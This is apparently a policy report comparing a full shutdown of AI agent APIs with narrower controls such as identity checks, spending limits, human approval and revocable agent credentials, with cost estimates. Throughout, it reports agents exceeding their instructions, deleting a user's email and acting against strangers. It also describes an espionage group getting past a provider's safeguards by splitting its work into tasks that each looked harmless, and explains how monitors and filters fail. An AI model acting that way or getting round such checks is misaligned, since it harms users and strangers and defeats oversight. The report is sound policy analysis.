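Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own chips, a victim might have been the first to notice. AISI notes that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model. Built-in refusals are a weak substitute for these controls because users can remove them. Kumari reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release.

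Some of this loss could outlast the shutdown. An offender who has paid for machines and learned to run a model on them has little reason to return when the API reopens. Honest customers would be more likely to come back, so the provider would mostly be monitoring the people least likely to misuse the API.

In extreme cases, the loss of monitoring could make a shutdown do more harm than good. Suppose a provider would have caught and banned an offender after 10 days. On private hardware, the same offender works at 70% effectiveness but keeps going for 40 days, which does as much damage as 28 days on the original model. Measured over the whole period, q is 2.8 instead of 0.7. If that were true of everyone who moved, the first example would give 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 2.8) = −0.24, meaning the shutdown would increase total harm by 24%. Most offenders are probably not so persistent, but an espionage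 group might well be.

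## What it would cost developers and businesses

A shutdown would mostly cut off honest customers. Each customer's loss would depend on how much of their work an agent does and how easily a person or another model could take it over. The evidence is best for software development, where researchers can count what people produce before and after they adopt agents. For office work, the evidence is mostly surveys.

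### Who depends on agents

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning it had moved beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The gap between larger and smaller organisations is unlikely to be chance, given 595 respondents from the former and 1,035 from the latter, though respondents may differ over what counts as scaling.

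Even firms that use agents don't use them everywhere. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all the survey's respondents said they were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A shutdown in mid-2026 would therefore have interrupted searches of company documents far more often than production lines.

Most firms also still had the staff to fall back on. Only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI told McKinsey that it had helped to shrink their workforce over the past year. A company whose accounts clerk now checks the invoice agent's work can ask the clerk to pay the bills again. But 39% expected AI to reduce their headcount in the coming year. Respondents to the previous survey had overestimated such cuts by more than half. Still, if some of the cuts now expected happen, the same shutdown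 will cost more in 2027 than it would have in 2026.

Another 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents. A finished program runs without the agent that wrote it, so these tools would mostly keep working unless they call a model themselves. But the organisation might struggle to repair or change them, and would have no vendor to ask for help.

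Firms that sell products built on another company's model are more exposed, because those products stop working when the API closes. Researchers who test agents for dangerous behaviour would lose access to the systems they study.

How much work agents do in public software projects depends heavily on the age of the project. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked for traces of agents in commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. In the projects it followed, commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Claude Code made half of the agent commits counted, so Anthropic alone could have interrupted about half of this work. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) looked only at new projects and found that agents had built a large proportion of them almost entirely. The true figures would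 be higher if they included agents that leave no trace.

### What one company gained

The most detailed evidence on what developers would lose comes from a single software company, whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, the sets of code changes they submitted for colleagues to review. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

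Not all of that increase came from AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate was that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. By that estimate, a developer who lost the tools and returned to the old level would submit 32% fewer pull requests, compared with 52% fewer using the raw figure of 2.09.

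Even 1.46 may be high, because the company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, which may have inflated the estimate. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects for adoption, one of about 14% and one statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the researchers think both methods understate a gain that grows with use. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

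By the end of the study, automated AI review also covered about 84% of pull requests, while the share with any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%. A shutdown might end AI review along with AI coding. People would have fewer new changes to review, but they would first have to clear the ones already waiting, about 90% of which an AI tool had written.

### Less code, but not much less software

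Customers benefit from software only once it is finished and released, and agents have increased releases much less than they have increased pull requests and commits.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. They compared the two over 30 weeks. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Autocomplete only suggests code as a person types, so a shutdown aimed at agents could leave it running. The last column below shows what would happen if developers lost their agents but kept autocomplete, and their output returned to the level autocomplete gave them.

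| Measure | Gain from autocomplete alone | Gain from autocomplete and agents | Fall if only the agents went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 40% | 180% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% | 15% |

For releases, the calculation is 1.10 ÷ 1.30 = 0.85, a drop of about 15%. The drop might be smaller in a short shutdown, because developers could finish and publish code that agents had already written.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and manage the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows the effect:

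output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to only 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code couldn't raise it above 1.26. A shutdown that then halved the code from 2 to 1 would reduce output by about 17%.

The effect on the public looks smaller still. The study also covers four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, where releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025. Total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, so few people would have missed the additional apps. But the marketplaces exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, and delaying that software could matter more.

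Occasional programmers would lose the most in relative terms. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A scientist who writes a little code to analyse data may depend on an agent more than a professional programmer does.

For business as a whole, survey evidence also suggests that AI has brought large gains to individuals and modest ones to firms. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, even though more large firms were scaling agents. These answers cover all uses of AI, including chat, which a shutdown of agents would not affect.

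### Provider revenue at stake

A rough estimate of what a provider would forgo takes four numbers:

revenue at stake = annual run rate ÷ 365 × agentic share × days

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. If agents bring in half of that revenue, blocking them from all of Anthropic's models for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June, would put roughly $1.7 billion at stake. The June order cost far less because it covered only two of the company's models.

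| Assumed agentic share | 1 day | 19 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $45 million | $0.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| One half | $89 million | $1.7 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Three quarters | $134 million | $2.5 billion | $12.0 billion |

The share of one half is an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement is SaaStr's OpenRouter figure of about 55%, which is the share of requests with tools, not the share of revenue. Agents' requests tend to be long, so their share of API revenue could well be higher. But a company's total revenue also includes chat subscriptions, which OpenRouter's figures leave out. If Anthropic couldn't separate agents from other traffic and closed everything, $3.4 billion would be at stake over the 19 days.

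Some of that money would still be spent. A customer who moved to OpenAI would reduce Anthropic's revenue but not the industry's, and a customer who postponed a job would pay for it later. The provider could lose more than the table shows if customers left permanently.

Customers' losses differ from providers' lost fees, because people buy a service only when they expect it to be worth more than its price. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted pull requests. Suppose such a developer's output, with AI, is worth $15,000 a month. If losing the agent reduces that output by 32%, the company loses $4,800 and saves $856 in fees, a net loss of about $3,900. If output instead falls by 15%, in line with the fall in releases, the net loss is about $1,400. In both cases, the customer loses more than the provider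 does. A firm that pays for agents and gets little from them could easily lose less than the provider.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Commercial disputes give some evidence of how much customers depend on one provider. Cursor is a code editor whose users can choose among models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, given OpenAI's experience with Elon Musk's other businesses. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

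Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) set out three choices for users:

- They could enter their own OpenAI API key in Cursor. That would keep chat and ordinary agent requests working, at the cost of a separate bill, but not autocomplete, agents running in the cloud or Cursor's automations.
- They could install Codex as an extension inside Cursor.
- They could pick another model from Cursor's menu.

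Most Cursor users could easily do without OpenAI's models when OpenAI withdrew them over SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the models served about 5% of user traffic, and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

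OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as expanding access. The editor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

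The case shows that a product with several suppliers can lose one fairly cheaply, but neither company seems to have published how many developers switched during those 96 days, so we can't tell from it what a cut-off costs. A shutdown of all agentic access, though, would have left Cursor's users with none of their three choices, because their own API keys would no longer have run agents, and Codex and the agents that run on Claude would have stopped.

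### How long switching takes

A single programmer can switch models in minutes, but switching is more work for a company. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests, stored memory and agent workflows as things that can tie a team to one supplier.

Some of what a team would need to move when switching agents is only text. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public files on GitHub named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md, both of which hold instructions for coding agents. A team could reuse a CLAUDE.md file with another company's agent after little editing, but testing the new agent would take longer.

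The company studied by He and colleagues changed its main coding tool from Cursor to Claude Code. Its Claude Code usage records begin in July 2025, and it retired Cursor in February 2026, so the two overlapped for about seven months. Output per developer rose by about 70% between July and the following April, so the change evidently didn't hold the company back much. But the company had no deadline and could keep using both tools, so the seven months don't show how long it would need to switch in an emergency.

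OpenClaw users had only a weekend to react to Anthropic's change of terms in April 2026, but for those who stayed with Claude, the cost was mainly a higher bill. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes to check its feeds does so 1,440 times in a 30-day month. If each check uses 20,000 tokens, the agent uses 28.8 million tokens a month. At the price AISI's tests imply for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, about $85 per 100 million tokens, the checks alone would cost $24, more than the $20 subscription had. The same checks would cost $13 with GLM-5.2 and 34 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real bills would vary, since AISI's prices come from simulated cyberattacks, but an owner who mostly wanted routine checks had an obvious financial reason to leave Claude.

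### Security work that would stop

A shutdown is especially risky for security teams because attackers may keep working while defenders can't. The June order interrupted searches for software flaws at companies with access to Mythos 5, and shutting down every provider's agents would interrupt this work for many more teams.

The defenders who had Mythos Preview found 10,000 vulnerabilities in about four months, or more than 80 a day. At that rate, a 19-day closure would have delayed about 1,600 discoveries. A delay does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw first or if the fix reaches users later as a result. For teams with a backlog of flaws to repair, 19 days without new discoveries might do very little harm.

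Teams that use agents to respond to attacks are less able to wait out a shutdown. A hospital that uses an agent to sort security alerts overnight needs it on the night of an attack, and working faster the next month won't make up for its absence. An open-weight model can do some of the agent's work, as one did for Hugging Face in July, if the team has set it up beforehand.

### Small firms

Large firms would probably lose more money in total, since more of them are scaling up their use of agents, but small firms would be more likely to go out of business.

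Suppose a start-up sells the invoice agent to 200 local businesses for $300 a month each. It earns $60,000 a month, spends $50,000 on staff and rent and pays its model provider $6,000, which leaves a profit of $4,000. If the API closes for 19 days of a 30-day month, the start-up has to refund $38,000 and saves $3,800 in model fees. It is $34,200 worse off, more than eight months' profit, even if every customer stays. The customers suffer much less, because paying their bills themselves for three weeks is inconvenient but doesn't threaten their businesses.

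A large company that uses an agent in its accounts department has staff who can take over the work if access is shut down. It may also have lawyers who negotiated a notice period and engineers who can connect another model. A small firm usually accepts the provider's standard terms. If it has no engineer, it may have to wait for a contractor to connect another model, while other firms in its position are looking for one too.

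A provider could refund a customer's unused API fees after a mistaken cut-off, but that would cover little of the damage. In this example, the start-up would get back or avoid paying $3,800 and still bear the other $34,200.

### What backup models and notice can save

A firm can reduce its losses by preparing a second model or by using a notice period to set one up. A simple formula shows how much each would save:

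loss = v × [t + (D − t) × (1 − q)] + c

Here v is the daily value of the agents' work, D is the length of the shutdown in days, t is the number of days the firm has no agent while it switches, q is how effective the substitute is compared with the original, and c is the cost of switching. The firm loses the full value of the agents' work for t days, then only the part the substitute doesn't replace. The cases below assume v is $10,000 and D is 19.

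| Invented case | t | q | c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm waits for the API to reopen | 19 | none | $0 | $190,000 |
| One provider closes without notice, and the firm switches to another | 5 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $84,000 |
| The same, with at least five days' notice | 0 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $39,000 |
| The same without notice, but with a tested backup | 0 | 0.9 | paid earlier | $19,000 |
| Every provider closes, and the firm sets up an open-weight model | 14 | 0.7 | $30,000 | $185,000 |

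Five days' notice would save this firm $45,000, though a provider could probably give it only before a planned closure, not during an attack. Extra notice saves a firm nothing once it has enough time to switch, and the 76 days OpenAI gave Cursor would have been ample for most customers.

A tested backup saves $65,000 compared with switching unprepared. If it costs $20,000 a year to build and maintain, it pays for itself only if the chance of such a shutdown is above about 31% a year. Few firms would put the risk that high. But the backup also helps when a provider has an ordinary outage, raises its prices or retires a model, so many firms could justify it without expecting a government order. Testing matters because a backup that has never run the firm's real tasks may fail unexpectedly, which would make t greater than zero.

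The second provider is useless as a backup if an order covers it too. In the last row, the firm takes two weeks to get an open-weight model working on rented machines, uses it for five days, and ends up only $5,000 better off than if it had waited. A firm that expected a long shutdown would build its own system, because over 90 days waiting would cost $900,000, while the open-weight model would hold the loss to about $466,000, including $960 a day in rent.

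## Restrictions narrower than a full shutdown

A full shutdown mostly hurts customers whose agents do no harm. Providers, banks and online shops already use narrower restrictions that leave most of those agents running. Some restrictions work only when somebody recognises a bad user or a bad request. Others, such as spending limits, apply to every agent and so reduce harm that nobody has noticed yet.

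### Verified customers

A provider can require customers to prove their identity before giving them access to a model. Someone banned for misuse then can't return just by using a new email address, and the police have a name with which to start an investigation.

Model providers already do some identity checking. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four tie requests to an authenticated account, which falls short of a bank's identity check. Anthropic also collects identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. Full checks on every customer would take a lot of work. Earlier proposals for such checks concerned companies that rent chips to train models, and those companies are few and easy to identify. A model API has far more customers, and software generates many of their requests.

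Knowing a customer's name is of little use without a record of what the customer did. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google normally keeps its logs for 90. If OpenAI linked a customer to an attack 40 days after it began, the logs from the first ten days might be gone.

Honest customers would lose some privacy, and a hobbyist who wanted to try an agent might have to wait for approval, but a government order could be more precise. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities in June 2026, it could perhaps have kept Fable 5 running for many Americans.

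Identity checks work best against petty offenders who keep opening new accounts. A state-backed group like GTG-1002 could set up a company with genuine papers, and a thief with a stolen API key passes as the victim. The checks also don't prevent accidents involving users who would pass them, such as Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her email.

### Dangerous capabilities for approved users only

A provider can also set a model to refuse certain requests from most customers but accept them from approved customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way. On 1 September 2026, it said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above "High" for cyber risk in its safety framework. According to Axios, the company said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

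Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Selected organisations got it first, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. An ordinary account therefore gave access to Astra but not to its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI also planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through Daybreak, the programme that customers can now name in their API requests.

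These terms restrict what a model will help with but don't otherwise limit agents, so the invoice agent could run on Astra without approval. They hinder programmers and security staff whose harmless requests look dangerous, as happened when Anthropic tightened Fable 5's classifier. They also give defenders time to find flaws, and defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found thousands.

Blocking only dangerous requests depends on a filter that can recognise them, and this is the weak point. GTG-1002 got past Anthropic's safeguards with tasks that each looked legitimate. Limiting access to approved users doesn't guarantee that their agents will behave well either. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a provider could find, yet agents in its tests, with some filters off, took actions against strangers on the internet.

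### Limits on time, money and number of agents

Suppose the invoice agent malfunctions at midnight and pays the plumber's $480 invoice again every five minutes. By the time its owner checks at 8 a.m., it has made 96 payments, totaling $46,080. A bank limit of $2,000 a day on the agent's payments would have stopped it after four, totaling $1,920, while the owner was still asleep.

Several limits can work together:

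harm ≤ n × a × h

A provider can limit the number of agents by capping how many each account may run, and limit the number of actions each agent takes by capping how long it may run. It has much less control over the most harm a single action can do. For example, a bank decides whether $480 or $48,000 can leave an account in one payment.

US banks have begun to set such limits on their own agents. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November and based largely on unnamed sources, describes measures that several banks adopted after the attack on Hugging Face:

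- They limit how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do.
- They restrict its credentials, and keep passwords and activity records where it can't reach them.
- They separate agents from critical systems, and test environments from daily operations.
- They are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started.
- They are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, in case they have to shut an agent down.

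No bank had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, so these limits have not been tested in a real incident. They probably cause little disruption if they fit normal work, since very few Claude Code turns last longer than 45 minutes.

A determined user can evade a provider's limits by restarting the agent or opening more accounts, so the limits need some form of identity check. Limits on actions per agent also do little against an attack that needs few actions from each agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 25 actions each, so a limit of 100 actions per agent would probably not have stopped them. Capping the number of agents working together at 20 might have slowed them considerably.

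### Human approval before irreversible actions

Payments, deletions and public posts are hard to undo, so an agent could be required to wait for a person to approve them. The software that runs the agent has to enforce this, because *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an instruction in a prompt only makes an unwanted action less likely. Yue told her agent to confirm before acting, but the software could instead have held each deletion until she clicked a button.

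A check at the bank is safer still, because an agent can't rewrite the bank's software even if it can rewrite its own harness. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

Requiring human approval is practical for one owner with one agent, but it becomes expensive for a company with many. If 100 agents each take ten actions a minute and one action in 50 needs approval, they generate 1,200 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle 120 an hour, so the company needs ten reviewers working at all times. Two reviewers could keep up at five seconds per request, but they would barely have time to read the requests.

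The reviewer may also miss risks that come from a combination of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but doing one after the other could leak the database. Kaptein and colleagues propose software outside the agent that compares each proposed action with everything the agent has done so far and alerts a person only when the combination looks risky. Their paper reports no experimental results, so it isn't known how often such software would miss a leak or interrupt harmless work.

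Requiring people to approve their agents' actions protects them from their own agents much better than it protects others from them. GTG-1002's operators, for example, approved each main step of their attacks. Approval protects victims better when the request goes to them. A confirmation request sent to an account holder's phone, for instance, could stop a thief's agent from emptying the stolen account.

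### Agent identities that can be revoked

An agent with a revocable identity would carry a digital credential that names its owner, lists what the agent may do and expires on a set date. A bank or shop would check the credential and a list of cancelled ones before carrying out a request. If the invoice agent began paying strangers, its owner could cancel the credential, and every service that checked the list would refuse the agent's next request.

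Unlike closing a model API, this restriction would work whatever model the agent used, including an open-weight one on a home computer. The owner's own bank login would also keep working.

Individual companies can already do much of this. Reuters reports that US banks are bringing agents into their identity and access management systems. Recognising another company's agent is harder. Ansari found that two of the three providers examined in most detail could authenticate an agent's tool calls and records, but that no provider had deployed a stronger form of authentication that outsiders could verify themselves. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that major lenders are refusing agent transactions until the industry has a secure way to verify agents.

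Even a shared system would miss an agent that hides what it is. A criminal's agent would sign in as a person instead of presenting a credential. Banks are already studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's login.

### Refusal by banks and other services

JPMorgan Chase bans outside AI agents from retail customers' accounts. On an earnings call on 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon explained, "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them" (quoted in Cybernews, *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*).

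The bank forbids third parties from obtaining a customer's login and signing in with it. An agent can still read some data through an open banking provider such as Plaid, which passes account information to other companies with the customer's permission. The agent can't send money or pay bills, and The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank has set no date for allowing this. The invoice agent might be able to check recent payments at turn 3, but its owner would have to pay the plumber.

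Other firms have set similar limits. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citigroup allows read-only access through approved open banking providers, and that the brokerage Charles Schwab is building its own read-only connection. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms.

The dispute is mostly about agents that use a customer's login with their consent. Customers may feel entitled to choose who helps them with their money. The banks say their terms require people to log in themselves, and that they can't reliably tell an authorised agent from a malicious bot. Axios found that some agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to go beyond their instructions. But the reports don't show widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

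It is also unclear who should pay when an agent sends money to the wrong place. JPMorgan warns customers that they may take on liability by authorising an outside agent. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are both rewriting their terms to address this.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earns the most interest. An extra three percentage points on $10,000 would earn the customer $300 more a year, partly at the bank's expense. Bank shares came under pressure in September after Meta's Muse agent topped the app download charts. JPMorgan was meanwhile testing Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' funds to maximise yield. Agents do pose a security risk, but a bank worried only about security could let them make small payments to people the customer has paid before.

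A service can protect itself from agents running on any model by refusing them access, as long as it recognises them. Schwab's chief executive put the number of blocked attempts at "tens and twenties" a week, which excludes agents the firm failed to spot. The ban also stops a careful bookkeeping agent as readily as one that a thief controls.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants large platforms to admit agents that meet certain standards. He published a draft bill on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Judging by a summary from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has the same main elements as the draft.

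Under the June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), consumers could appoint an agent to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to provide an interface for such agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. The agents would have these duties:

- They must keep the user's data reasonably secure and use it only for the task, never for advertising, profiling or sale.
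- They must not benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- They must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- They must keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request.
- They may pass their authority to another agent only with the user's specific permission, which the user can withdraw.

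Users could not waive these protections. The company behind an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and take reasonable steps to make the agent comply. The FTC could deregister a company for violations, and each affected user would count separately toward any fine.

The bill would regulate how agents behave without shutting down the models they run on. If the invoice agent paid a stranger, it would breach its duty to follow directions, but the money would already be gone. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle whether the customer, the seller, the platform or the agent's provider would bear the loss.

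Enforcement could be slow. A company might register by declaring its own compliance, and the FTC or a certification body would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Platforms could act sooner by shutting out an agent that failed their security standards, but they would have to report the reason to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal.

Warner cited the reports about bank accounts as a reason to pass the bill. Yet the bill would probably weaken a blanket ban like JPMorgan's, because its definition of a platform includes personal finance services. A large bank could block unregistered or insecure agents but would have to give the rest access. The FTC could narrow what agents may do in finance, so the bank might not have to allow every kind of payment.

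The bill is poorly suited to home-made agents. Someone who runs OpenClaw for personal use would count as a provider and have to register, which few owners seem likely to do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user.

Even registered agents may be hard to check. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) supports the goal of having agents serve their users but calls keeping them faithful, and verifying that they are, "a very hard technical problem". The bill would therefore give honest companies clear rules and users some redress, but it could not replace a way to stop an agent quickly.

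### Which controls are ready now

In September 2026, Ansari rated 20 controls that governments or companies could apply while a model is running. Fifteen are deployable today, meaning a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. They include all seven controls that intervene directly in what a system does, such as rate limits, permissions for agent actions and an off-switch. Of the other five, two could be ready in two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

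Those ratings apply to models on the servers of large commercial providers, not to models on users' own hardware. They also don't mean that a control would withstand an attack. Ansari assessed that separately for 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and someone who modifies the model or builds software around it. The table shows how many of the 12 fall under each rating.

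| Control | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated accounts and request tracing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Access control by customer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Filters on output and capabilities | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rate limits | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Permissions for agent actions | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Signed tool calls and agent records | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Off-switch for a running deployment | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

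Filters perform worst, which is a concern for releases that rely on them, such as Astra's. A provider's ability to shut a model down is adequate in only two cases, so it is no more robust than most of the narrower controls.

Ansari considers the ready controls dependable only when the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. He considers none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness of seven controls, agreed on five and rated the other two slightly less ready.

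### When narrow measures would be too slow

The case for a full shutdown is strongest when the provider knows that customers' agents are doing serious harm but can't find the accounts in time. Anthropic spent ten days banning GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them. Even a good detector would mostly flag innocent accounts, and closing the API to everyone doesn't require one.

Closing every major American provider would be worthwhile only if the harm were very large. Suppose a targeted response takes ten days and closing customer access during that time would prevent 61% of the harm, as in an earlier example. If the closure cost customers and providers $500 million a day, the attack would have to be doing more than about $820 million of damage a day to justify it. A few break-ins by spies would do far less damage than that. A botnet on the scale Amodei fears could do that much, but closing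 customer access would help only if the botnet depended on customers' accounts.

Compensating victims afterwards is a poor remedy for large-scale damage. In response to the reports about bank accounts, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an AI company could repay a single victim. But if rogue agents drained hundreds of billions of dollars from millions of accounts, he said, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would get back far less than they lost, according to Common Dreams.

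A provider could first slow every agent down, which is part of the AI Kill Switch Act's graduated response. At one request a minute per account, the invoice agent would still pay a bill in about five minutes. An attacker making two requests a second on one account would drop to less than 1% of that speed. Coding agents would become almost useless, so programmers would lose nearly as much as in a shutdown.

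Slowing agents down seems the better first step when each action does little harm, but it would fail against an attack that needs few actions. The Hugging Face attackers averaged 25 actions each. At one request a minute, an agent with its own account could take that many in under half an hour. If such an attack threatened hospitals and the provider couldn't tell which accounts were involved, the provider would have good reason to close the API to all agents at once.

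| Measure | Speed | Harms it reaches | False positives | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified customers | Slow, since a ban must wait for someone to notice misuse | Repeated misuse through new accounts | People without the right documents | Delay and some loss of privacy |
| Approved access to dangerous capabilities | Immediate, if the filter recognises the request | Hacking and other specialist misuse of hosted models | Security staff and programmers whose work looks dangerous | Refusals or a weaker model for some tasks |
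| Limits on time, money and numbers | Immediate once an agent reaches the limit | Runaway agents and harm that builds up over many actions | Unusually long or large jobs | Low, if the limits fit normal work |
| Human approval | Immediate, if the agent can't bypass the check | Mistaken payments, deletions and posts | Harmless actions that have to wait | Staff time, which grows with the number of agents |
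| Revocable agent identities | Fast once somebody decides to revoke | Known agents on any model, at services that check | Honest agents whose credentials someone cancels by mistake | Registration and changes to software |
| Refusal by services | Immediate, if the service recognises the agent | Harm at that service, from agents on any model | Every useful agent that the service blocks | Customers do the work themselves |
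| Full shutdown | Seconds to hours after the decision | Harm by customers' agents on the closed APIs, until they switch models | Every harmless agent on those APIs | Very high |
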